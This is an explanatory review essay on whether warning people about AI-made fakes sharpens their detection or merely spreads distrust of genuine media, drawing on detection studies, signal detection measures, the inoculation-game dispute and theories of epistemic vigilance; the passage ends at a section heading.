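# Does awareness of AI fakes sharpen judgement or spread distrust?

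## Two predictions about warning people of AI fakes

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has made or substantially altered. Much of this material, such as film effects, voice assistants and joke pictures, deceives nobody. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person or event as real when it is not. Since the late 2010s, journalists, teachers, governments and researchers have been telling the public that deepfakes exist and are getting harder to spot. Researchers in psychology and communication have also studied whether these warnings make people better at telling fake from genuine content, or lead them to believe less of everything, including what is true.

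Believing a fake, or even half believing one, can do harm. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in northwest England, an AI-made picture spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 passenger and freight services ran late, as 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reported. Perhaps nobody at Network Rail was convinced by the picture. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, said in a parliamentary answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), that the company had treated it like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. A fake can therefore do damage as soon as ignoring it looks riskier than acting on it.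 People also make the opposite error. In March 2026, social media users dismissed a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI because a trick of light seemed to give him a sixth finger, as Chopra reported in *What's real anymore?* (2026).

One prediction is that warning people about AI fakes sharpens their judgement. People who know that fakes circulate would look more closely, check sources and notice errors such as garbled shop signs, so they would reject more fakes while still accepting genuine content. The other prediction is that warnings spread distrust. People would become more likely to call anything fake without getting better at spotting fakes, so they would believe less of both genuine and fake content.

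A warning can also sharpen judgement and spread distrust at the same time. Suppose a viewer sees ten genuine clips and ten fakes, and before any warning she believes eight of the genuine clips and six of the fakes (the numbers are invented). If a warning sharpens her judgement, she might then believe eight genuine clips and three fakes. If it only makes her distrustful, she might believe five and three, which leaves the gap between genuine and fake as small as before. If it does both, she might believe seven and two. Her gap has widened, and most tests would score her as improved, but she now rejects a genuine clip that she used to accept. Whether she is better off overall depends on what that clip showed. Researchers therefore try to measure sensitivity, the ability to tell fake from genuine, separately from response bias, the tendency to favour one answer.

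### Three ways of raising awareness

A general warning tells people that AI fakes exist or are dangerous, without telling them which items are fake. Chopra quotes one from Thomas Nowotny, an AI researcher at the University of Sussex, who thinks everyone should start treating photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay". In October 2026 CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported an estimate by Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. A viewer who believes either statement has a reason to doubt more, but has learned nothing about the particular video she is watching. Experts also disagree on what to advise. In Chopra's article, Hannah Covington of the News Literacy Project urges people not to let AI undermine their willingness to trust anything.

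An item label is a notice on a particular item saying that it is AI-made or fake. It can settle whether that item is genuine, if it appears in time. An account on X posted an AI video of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai collapsing, and the video drew more than 12 million views before a Community Note, X's crowd-written label, appeared on it.

Training teaches people what to look for, usually with examples. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) describe a half-hour session for US intelligence analysts that used 50 AI images and seven real ones. The instructor covered five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, an overly glossy style, objects that could not work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense.

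The two predictions apply differently to labels, training and general warnings. A label gives people information about the item, and training teaches them a skill. A general warning does neither, so it can sharpen judgement only by getting people to use skills they already have.

### How well people detect fakes unaided

People have modest skill at telling fakes from genuine items. Researchers usually test this by asking them to sort a mix that is about half fake and half genuine, so guessing scores 50%.

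How well people spot fake still images depends heavily on which tool made the fakes and how carefully. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 adults aged 18 to 30 forty faces, half of them photographs and half generated by Adobe Firefly, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants sorted 65.5% correctly. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used ChatGPT to create a fictional counterpart to each of 96 real photographs, copying the background, the lighting and the person's gender and ethnicity. They then adjusted colour, contrast and blur by hand so that picture quality would not reveal the fakes. Their 110 participants sorted 43% correctly, worse than guessing, because they took most of the ChatGPT faces for photographs. Practice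 may explain part of the difference, since Ivory's participants had first studied labelled examples and done a few trials with feedback.

Some people spot AI fakes better than others. Gray, Davis and colleagues found in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) that "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional memory for faces, beat ordinary viewers at spotting faces from an older type of generator. Kamali and colleagues gave their intelligence analysts unlimited time and more varied scenes, and the analysts scored 72% before training.

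Voices seem harder to judge. Ivory's participants also heard real speakers and clones from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and got only 54.0% right. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same company's tool to clone 220 speakers. Their 300 listeners got about 64% right, and did better with longer clips. In a second experiment, closer to a fraudulent phone call, listeners heard a real voice and then its clone, with no hint that AI was involved. About 80% of the time, they judged that the same person was speaking. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether cloned voices strike people as more human than real voices, as some AI faces do compared with real faces, and found no such effect.

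In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on silent videos of everyday scenes. The fakes came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and accuracy was 62.5%. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found 60% accuracy among 87 viewers, who caught 79% of clips that a generator had animated from a still image but 43% of those it had made from a text description alone.

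The best evidence that fakes are improving comes from Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*. They showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of one person speaking. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two existing collections, but only 52.6% of those from seven recent video generators. The same people judged all three sets in the same sitting, so a change in the audience cannot explain the drop. Clips that LTX 2.3 generated from a frame of real footage were the hardest to detect. Viewers called them fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called genuine clips fake (24.0%), so they could not tell the two apart. Fakes from other current generators are still detectable, and viewers caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine. Older averages are mostly out of date. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers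 by Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people detected fakes at close to chance, but it pooled fakes from tools that newer ones have since replaced.

The table separates the fakes people caught from the genuine items they accepted, because overall accuracy combines them and the difference matters for both predictions. It adds *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of deepfake videos in which overall accuracy was 76%.

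| Medium | Study | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Kramer and colleagues | 20% | 62% |
| Faces | Ivory and colleagues | 57% | 74% |
| Voices | Ivory and colleagues | 51% | 56% |
| Voices | Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% |
| Video | Xue and colleagues | 62% | 63% |
| Video | Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% |
| Video | Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 76% |
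| Video | *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% |

In every row, people judged genuine items more accurately than fakes, though the difference was slight for Xue's participants. Yet they also rejected between a fifth and nearly half of the genuine items, even though nobody had formally warned them. This is partly because the test tells people that some of the items are fake, which works as a mild general warning. Ivory and colleagues make this point about their own data, and expect people to be more trusting and worse at catching fakes when they haven't been told to look for them.

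Skill in one medium may also be little help in another. Ivory's team gave the same people both the face task and the voice task to look for a general ability to spot fakes. Performance with faces accounted for about 2% of the variation in performance with voices, and the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The result is not conclusive, because voice scores were so close to chance that there was little skill to compare. Easier clones might have revealed a stronger link. People who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices, although their confidence tracked their accuracy only for faces. The video studies found misplaced confidence as well. The weakest quarter of Xue's participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%.

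This makes it urgent to know which of the two predictions is right. A warning can make people look again. If they find nothing, as would happen with the LTX clips, they can only change how readily they say "fake", and the more readily they say it, the more genuine material they will disbelieve. Judgement can still sharpen where people can check something other than the item itself, or where visible or audible flaws remain, though such flaws become rarer as generators improve.

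### Where the worry about distrust came from

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that awareness of deepfakes could itself do harm, because the more the public learns about them, the more easily someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. They named this advantage the liar's dividend. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* described an early case from Gabon, where soldiers who attempted a coup cited a suspicious video of the president as part of their motive. Forensic analysts never found any alteration in the video. At that time the security company Deeptrace knew of no disinformation campaign that had actually used a deepfake.

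Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, described a spiral in which fabricated content leads to uncertainty, then distrust, then cynicism. Their 2020 experiment tested the first steps. They showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a 2018 video in which the comedian Jordan Peele voices a synthetic Barack Obama. The four-second version contained only a crude insult to Donald Trump, and the 26-second version included the lead-up to it. The full 70-second version also revealed Peele as the speaker and ended with a warning about deepfakes. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever said this about Trump.

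Only about 15% of people believed it after the four-second cut, 16% after the 26-second cut and 17% after the full version, differences too small to be meaningful. More people answered "I don't know" after the two deceptive cuts (35.1% and 36.9%) than after the full version (27.5%). People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had trusted it beforehand.

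The experiment supports less than its reputation suggests. Every group saw a deepfake, so it compares deceptive cuts with a revealing one and cannot show how deepfakes affect trust overall. The link from uncertainty to distrust is a correlation. The implied effect of the deceptive cuts on trust was tiny (0.015 points on a four-point scale) and concerned only news on social media. In *New article*, Chadwick (2020) complained that the Washington Post's headline for the pair's summary "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

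The full version left people less uncertain, but it also showed them that this particular clip was a fake, which a general warning never does. The 26-second cut is closer to a general warning, because in it the synthetic Obama says that "our enemies" can make anyone appear to say anything. Viewers of that cut were no less uncertain than those who saw only the insult.

People can doubt a video even when it is real. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which some participants watched an unaltered educational video about viruses. In the last experiment, 14% of these participants said the video had been digitally altered, 39% did not know, and fewer than half correctly said it had not. Across that experiment as a whole, people who suspected alteration also found the video less credible. Vaccari and Chadwick had allowed that lower trust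 might be healthy scepticism, which leads people to question where information comes from while still recognising what is accurate, or might become cynicism, but they could not distinguish the two with their question about trust.

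## Telling sharper judgement from general distrust

Researchers can tell healthy scepticism from cynicism by having people judge both genuine and fake items, then comparing how often they believe the fakes with how often they doubt the genuine items. Signal detection theory is the standard tool for this. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, illustrates it with a blip on a radar screen, which may be a plane or static. An operator who reports every faint blip misses few planes but raises many false alarms, and waiting for a strong blip reduces the false alarms but misses more planes. The number of planes an operator catches therefore depends on how readily they report blips, as well as on skill.

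### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose every clip leaves a viewer with some impression of how fake it looks. Fakes look more fake on average, but some are convincing and some genuine clips look odd. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for genuine clips and one for fakes. The viewer sets a threshold and calls a clip fake whenever the impression exceeds it.

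H, the hit rate, is the share of fakes that she calls fake. FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of genuine clips that she calls fake. From these two shares a researcher can work out her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), and her response bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

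Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the viewer is guessing. Bias (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. If c is 0, she is as likely to miss a fake as to reject a genuine clip. A positive c means she wants stronger signs before she says "fake", so she leans towards "real", and a negative c means she leans towards "fake".

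Shykula's viewers caught fewer recent fakes than Xue's (53% against 62%), but they also called fewer genuine clips fake (24% against 37%). Their d′, which measures how well viewers tell fakes from genuine clips, works out at about 0.8, against about 0.6 for Xue's viewers. They caught fewer fakes because they were more reluctant to say "fake", which is what c measures; theirs is about 0.3, against roughly zero. The two groups saw different clips, so the figures don't show which group was better at spotting fakes. For the LTX clips in Shykula's study, d′ is about 0.04, which is close to chance.

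### How distrust can pass for improvement

In an invented example, a viewer has a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 0.3. A warning makes her more suspicious, which lowers c to 0, but no more skilled, so d′ stays at 1.2. She now catches 73% of fakes instead of 62%, and rejects 27% of genuine items instead of 18%. The difference between the two rates, H − FA, is a simple measure of discernment, and it rises from 0.434 to 0.452. A researcher who looked only at that difference would record a small improvement in her judgement.

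The table shows how she judges a feed of 1,000 items, 50 of them fake. The last row shows what would happen if the warning made her even more suspicious.

| c | H | FA | H − FA | Fakes caught (of 50) | Genuine items doubted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (before the warning) | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.434 | 31 | 175 |
| 0 (after the warning) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.452 | 36 | 261 |
| −0.3 (after a stronger warning) | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.434 | 41 | 363 |

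The first warning leads her to catch about 5 more fakes and to doubt about 86 more genuine items. Her accuracy would rise from 71.7% to 72.6% in a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine items, but in the feed it falls from 80.6% to 72.6%. After the stronger warning, her discernment score is the same as at the start, but she doubts twice as many genuine items.

The difference score can also rise by much more than 0.018 without any change in ability. If d′ stays at 2 and c falls from 1 to 0.5, the hit rate rises from 0.50 to 0.69 while the false-alarm rate rises only from 0.02 to 0.07, so the difference score rises from 0.48 to 0.62. This happens because the threshold moves through the middle of the distribution for fakes but only through the tail of the distribution for genuine items, so the number of items judged fake grows more among fakes. A result that looks like a targeted effect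 on fakes can therefore come from suspicion alone.

### When doubting more pays

More suspicion can still be worthwhile, depending on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the base rate, the share of items that are fake, and let x be how fake an item looks, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. If the curves are bell curves of equal width, a fake is e^(d′x) times as likely as a genuine item to give an impression of strength x. The odds that an item is fake are therefore p to 1 − p before the viewer looks at it, and p × e^(d′x) to 1 − p afterwards.

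If she calls the item genuine, she risks the cost of a miss. If she calls it fake, she risks the cost of a false alarm. Her best threshold is the point x = c at which the two expected costs are equal:

p × e^(c·d′) × (cost of a miss) = (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

c·d′ = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

In the invented feed p is 0.05, so (1 − p)/p is 19. The logarithm is zero, and c = 0 is the best threshold, only if a missed fake is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The warning can help her at a slightly lower ratio. It adds 86 false alarms and prevents about 5.4 misses, so she gains from it once a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

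If the two errors are equally bad, her best c is about 2.5. She would then accept nearly everything, catching one or two of the 50 fakes and doubting about one genuine item. Because her skill is modest and fakes are rare, an item that looks fake to her is still probably genuine. If her skill improved to a d′ of 3 and the errors were still equally bad, her best c would be about 1, and she would catch 35 of the 50 fakes while doubting only 6 genuine items.

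Some of the disagreement among experts about what to tell the public may therefore come from different assumptions about p and about how much harm each error does. If half of what people see is fake, as Farid estimates for widely viewed content, c = 0 is best even when both errors are equally harmful. If 5% is fake, c = 0 is best only when believing a fake does 19 times as much harm as dismissing something genuine. The harm also varies from case to case. A finance clerk who gets a phone call from a familiar voice asking for an urgent transfer can lose a fortune by believing a clone, but loses only a few minutes by ringing back. For Network Rail, dismissing a genuine picture of a broken bridge was the more dangerous error, because it could have killed people.

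### The dispute over discernment scores

Many misinformation studies have tested people only on false items. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (2023), Guay, Berinsky and colleagues object that someone who believes less false news after an intervention may simply believe less news of any kind. They argue that rejecting true news is also harmful, and people see far more true news than false. They recommend discernment as the main outcome, usually measured as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Researchers should then check the two averages separately to see which of them changed.

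Guay and colleagues acknowledge that this score rests on the value judgement that believing one false item is exactly as bad as believing one true item is good. They ask researchers to state that assumption before collecting data or to choose other weights, such as counting true items more heavily because they are much more common.

Batailler and colleagues applied d′ and c to judgements of fake news in a 2022 reanalysis of two earlier papers. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke went further in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (2023), arguing against discernment scores altogether. They use Higham's own marking as an example. He had taught in Canada, where the average student essay got about 70%, and then moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He re-marked his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%, changing the standard for each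 mark but not his opinion of any essay.

They then modelled people who were equally able to tell true headlines from false ones but used a 1 to 7 rating scale differently. The gap between the average ratings for true and false headlines was 0.997 when people spread their ratings across the scale, 1.184 when they applied stricter standards for every rating, and 2.180 when they mostly gave 1s and 7s. Favouring the ends of the scale therefore more than doubled their apparent discernment.

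Higham and colleagues prefer to measure the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A researcher treats each point on the rating scale in turn as the cut-off between "true" and "false", plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off, and measures the area under the resulting curve. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. In the three modelled cases AUC varied by only 0.019. Unlike d′, AUC doesn't assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change just because people move their threshold.

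Discernment scores can be calculated from averages, which are all that many published studies report. For this reason, Pfänder and Altay had to use difference scores in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pooled 303 results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and erred slightly towards disbelief. Where raw data were available, d′ and c supported the same main findings. The two methods can thus give similar results about how people judge news in general, but they are more likely to differ when something shifts people's thresholds, as a warning about fakes may do. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) therefore chose signal detection over discernment in *Echoes of Doubt*, their experiment on videos about generative AI.

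The two sides are partly answering different questions. H − FA shows whether people's answers got better on balance, if both kinds of error matter equally and fakes are as common as genuine items. Sensitivity shows whether people got better at telling the two apart. Neither measure is enough to tell whether a warning does good in a real feed, because that also depends on how common fakes are there and on a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. The second step that Guay and colleagues recommend, looking at genuine items separately, does guard against the worst mistake, because it would show the invented viewer's false alarms rising from 18% to 27%. Higham's objection applies fully to studies that report only H − FA.

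### The inoculation games

The most important test of this argument comes from games that teach people about misinformation in general. They are based on inoculation theory, the idea that a weakened dose of manipulation helps people resist stronger doses later. In *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played, players spend about 15 minutes producing fake news and gaining followers with six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Researchers had people rate news items before and after playing, and most concluded that the games made players better at spotting misinformation.

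*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these papers, with data from 17,867 people. It compared eight sets of ratings from people who played one of the games with five from control groups, who played Tetris or nothing. AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations among the players and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.61). The tendency to answer "false" rose by 0.57 standard deviations among the players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference (p = 0.012). On this evidence, the games mainly made people more suspicious.

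One of the five papers, by Basol and colleagues, shows how the original conclusion could arise. Participants rated 18 false posts and three true ones, but the analysis left out the true ones. Belief in the false posts fell after the game, which suggested that it had worked. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included the true posts, they found that AUC had barely changed, from 0.73 before the game to 0.75 after, while players had become more inclined to call everything unreliable.

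The largest dataset, from 13,564 players, did show a gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount it because its two true items were news that almost everyone had heard, such as Donald Trump's plan for a wall on the Mexican border. Players rated these items an average of 6.10 out of 7 before the game, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt such familiar news. They were less sure about the false items, which the researchers had made up, so those ratings were easier to lower. This explanation was made after the fact, but the datasets with more obscure true items support it, because in those the games produced suspicion without a clear gain in ability.

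A separate group reached the same result with more true items. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of students repeat the Basol experiment on 353 people, using eight true tweets and 24 false ones. Playing *Bad News* lowered belief in the false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true ones by 0.51, and it did not improve AUC.

It is harder to establish why the players grew suspicious. They may have seen the items just as before but demanded more evidence before believing any of them, or they may have started to see manipulation in true items as well as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that reputable newspapers also use emotional and polarising language, so a player who has learned to spot it will find it in true stories too. Both processes produce the same hit and false-alarm rates, so researchers cannot use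 bias measures to tell them apart. People who learn to spot AI fakes could also start to see signs of fakery in genuine items, as when viewers who had learned to count fingers found a sixth one in the genuine video of Netanyahu.

One reply from researchers who work on inoculation is *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In it, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) accepted that the games might affect how people judge real news and tried adding exercises with feedback. In one experiment, sensitivity, or the ability to tell real news from false, rose by 0.06 standard deviations with the exercises and did not rise significantly with the game alone. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who list these signal detection results in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, call gains of this size negligible.

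The other reply challenges the reanalysis itself. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improve discrimination. Stafford quotes their conclusion that this happens without response bias. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, helped to create *Bad News*, so the team has a stake in the answer, as do the critics who have published several papers against the games.

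Both camps now use signal detection, so their disagreement is about what the data show. Simchon's team had many more experiments and included videos, which makes small gains easier to detect. The earlier comparison relied on only five control groups and could easily have missed a small gain. Inoculation may well sharpen judgement somewhat, but Basol's experiment, as first analysed, was not evidence of this, because plain suspicion would also reduce belief in false posts.

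### Too many fakes, and drops that tests miss

Experiments usually contain a far larger share of fakes than real feeds do. In tests of AI fakes, about half the items tend to be fake, and Basol's participants saw six false posts for every true one. Overall accuracy or discernment in such a test gives false alarms much less weight than they would have in daily life. Researchers can correct this afterwards by using the measured H and FA to calculate the number of errors at a realistic base rate, as in the table above.

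The mix of true and false items in a test also affects how participants answer, and this effect is harder to correct for. As Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note, changing the share of signals is a classic way to shift people's thresholds. People who discover during a test that most items are false will start to say "false" more often, whichever game they played between tests. This might explain part of the shift after *Bad News*, but not the shift after *Go Viral!*, whose tests had equal numbers of true and false items. A control group that sees the same mix helps, because researchers can compare the change in c, the measure of the threshold, between warned and unwarned people. The value of c itself is a poor guide to how those people behave at home, where nobody has told them to look for fakes.

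The other trap is to treat a result that is not statistically significant as evidence of no effect. Suppose a warning lowers belief in genuine items by an estimated 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 8 points to a rise of 2 (again, invented numbers). Because the interval includes zero, researchers may report no significant effect on genuine items, and readers may conclude that the warning did no harm. But a drop of 3 points would mean about 28 more doubted items among the 950 genuine ones in the feed, and a drop of 8 points would mean 76.

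Tests with few genuine items are especially likely to miss a real drop. A participant who judges only two can score 0%, 50% or 100%, so the average is noisy. Partly for this reason, Graham and colleagues used eight true tweets instead of Basol's three. A significant drop for fakes and a non-significant drop for genuine items also don't establish sharper judgement, because the two drops may be almost the same size. Researchers have to test the difference between them directly.

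The same caution applies to findings of no improvement. Seabrooke and colleagues followed up a study of 1,002 people in India in which *Bad News* had raised sensitivity by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke's team swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants and found that sensitivity fell slightly, by 0.04. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30. The result is strong evidence against a gain of 0.45, but it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.1, and the team accepts that a larger sample might have shown some improvement.

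To show that a warning leaves belief in genuine items intact, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest drop that would matter, say 2 percentage points, then check whether the data rule out a drop that large. If fakes are rare, even a 2-point drop can outweigh the benefit of catching more fakes, so the margin has to be narrow and the study large.

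## Epistemic vigilance and the reasons to doubt real footage

Researchers can use measures of sensitivity and bias to tell whether a warning made people more suspicious, but not why, or whether the extra suspicion was a mistake. Psychologists and communication researchers have proposed rival accounts of how people decide what to believe, each with implications for how a warning would affect them. Philosophers have asked how strong video is as evidence once convincing fakes exist. If video is now weaker evidence than it was, it is reasonable to believe genuine footage somewhat less, even though researchers would score this as an error in an experiment.

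### Checks on the speaker and on the message

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to decide whether to accept what others communicate. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that human communication depends on these checks. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to influence listeners, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening did more harm than good. Listeners would then stop paying attention, and speakers would have no reason to talk. Since people still communicate, Sperber and colleagues infer that people adjust their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average.

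Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is not distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People track where others are heading, mostly without realizing it, and pay closer attention when someone looks aggressive or absent-minded. They can walk at ease because everyone pays a little attention to the others.

To rely on a speaker, listeners must believe that the speaker is competent and honest. Both qualities can vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but a less reliable one when she is selling a print. Judging every speaker afresh on every topic would take too much effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, ratings of a stranger's trustworthiness made after seeing the face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73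 with ratings made without a time limit.

Listeners also check the message itself. Understanding a statement already brings related beliefs to mind, so noticing a conflict with them takes little extra effort. The listener's response depends on how sure she is of the source and of her own belief. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, she ignores him. If a man she took for 22 says he is 29, she corrects her guess. If a friend she trusts says that Gil is 22, and she had thought Gil was a doctor, she must trust either her friend or her belief about Gil's job less.

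A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument. For example, Barbara thinks Steve has a new girlfriend but knows Andy will not take her word for it, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can then judge for himself how well the conclusion follows. Sperber and colleagues think the main function of reasoning is to help speakers persuade wary listeners and help listeners avoid being persuaded too easily.

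### Poor lie detectors among mostly honest people

In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects to this account on the grounds that people are bad at detecting deception. He accepts that they look out for it. But in experiments they tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Lying has few outward signs, and people rely on the wrong ones. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars look away more than truth-tellers, six found that they do so less, and 35 found no relationship.

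Michaelian also questions the evidence from children. Young children in these experiments preferred information from a "kind" puppet to information from a "mean" one, but the experimenters had told them which was which, so the results do not show that children can spot a liar unaided. He concludes that communication is reliable mainly because most people are honest most of the time, and that vigilance adds a little through slow, deliberate checking, which works well but which people seldom do.

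Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replied that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. Similarly, a low burglary rate on a street where everyone locks their doors does not show that locks are useless. The reply has some force, because listeners can deter lying even if they don't detect lies immediately. A liar exposed by the facts a week later still loses her reputation, but a typical laboratory test, in which people judge videotaped strangers, leaves out this delayed exposure.

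However, deterrence is little help to someone looking at a deepfake. She has to judge the clip when she sees it, and its maker may have no reputation to lose. An anonymous account can post a fake, lose its followers and start again under another name. Sperber's reply therefore works better for conversation among people who know one another than for a social media feed.

By contrast, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion. According to his truth-default theory, summarised in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the possibility of deception does not even come to mind until then. A trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a statement the listener knows to be false, or a tip from someone else. Levine regards this default as useful because most messages are honest and people could not function if they had to verify all of them.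 The drawback is that they sometimes fall for a lie.

Sperber's team had already criticised an earlier version of this idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, on whose work Levine draws. They asked how people could recognise a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one. Gilbert's group had shown participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. They predicted that participants distracted at that moment would later remember false statements as true, and the participants did, as if belief came first and rejection took extra work. But no one can conclude anything useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance. People may therefore believe by default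 mainly when they have no stake in the answer, as with much of what they scroll past on a phone.

People who monitor for deceit but are seldom aware of doing so would behave much like people who believe by default and occasionally have doubts triggered. The accounts differ more clearly on what happens once people are on their guard. Levine's first deception experiment, with Steven McCornack in 1990, made some participants suspicious, but even the most suspicious group leaned towards belief. Levine writes in *When to believe lies* that in the wider research too, people forewarned of possible deceit have still believed more often than they doubted.

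### Warnings with and without a usable cue

A general warning might tell a viewer that deepfakes are common and that nobody can spot them by eye. On the account of Sperber and colleagues, she would then trust clips with no visible flaws less than before and rely instead on who posted them and whether they fit what she already believes. Her doubt should then fall mostly on unfamiliar sources and surprising or unwelcome content, which would improve her judgement only as far as such items really are more often fake. In an experiment that removes the source and shows bland scenes, she can use neither check, so the warning can change only her threshold for saying "fake". A warning is itself a message, so it should have less effect on people who distrust whoever issues it.

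Michaelian's account implies that people warned about fakes would check clips carefully for a while, but by unreliable signs. They would look for whatever they believe gives a fake away, find it in some genuine clips too, and soon tire of the effort. On Levine's theory, the warning is a trigger that makes viewers consider deception. They call more things fake but still lean towards "real", and their accuracy hardly changes. Presumably they go back to accepting clips by default once they forget the warning.

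All three accounts thus imply that a warning without a usable cue improves sensitivity little or not at all. They disagree about how far suspicion can go. Levine reports that he has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data. Sperber and colleagues set no such limit, and they describe behaviour in other species that resembles cynicism. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has repeatedly given false ones, perhaps because they come to treat its calls as noise. People who see enough fakes might start to treat video the same way.

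Unlike general suspicion, a good cue should help viewers catch more fakes without rejecting many more genuine clips. In an invented example, a viewer catches 60% of fakes and wrongly rejects 30% of genuine clips. She then learns that a popular generator leaves a small mark in one corner, which appears on 40% of the fakes she sees and 1% of genuine clips. If she rejects every marked clip and judges the rest as before, she catches 76% of the fakes and rejects 31% of the genuine clips, assuming that marked clips were no easier to judge than the others. Her d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.2. To catch 76% through suspicion alone, she would have to reject about 47% of the genuine clips.

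All three accounts leave room for this kind of gain, though Levine's research suggests choosing cues carefully. He thinks people detect lies poorly when they rely on how others come across, and that there are much better ways to avoid being fooled. On this view, advice to check whether an event happened should work better than advice to look for odd blinking. The belief about gaze shows the danger of a bad cue. It seems so plausible that police training manuals have repeated it, as Michaelian notes, but it doesn't help distinguish liars from honest people. A warning that teaches viewers an outdated sign of fakery could likewise make them more confident without making them more accurate.

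### How gullible people are about news

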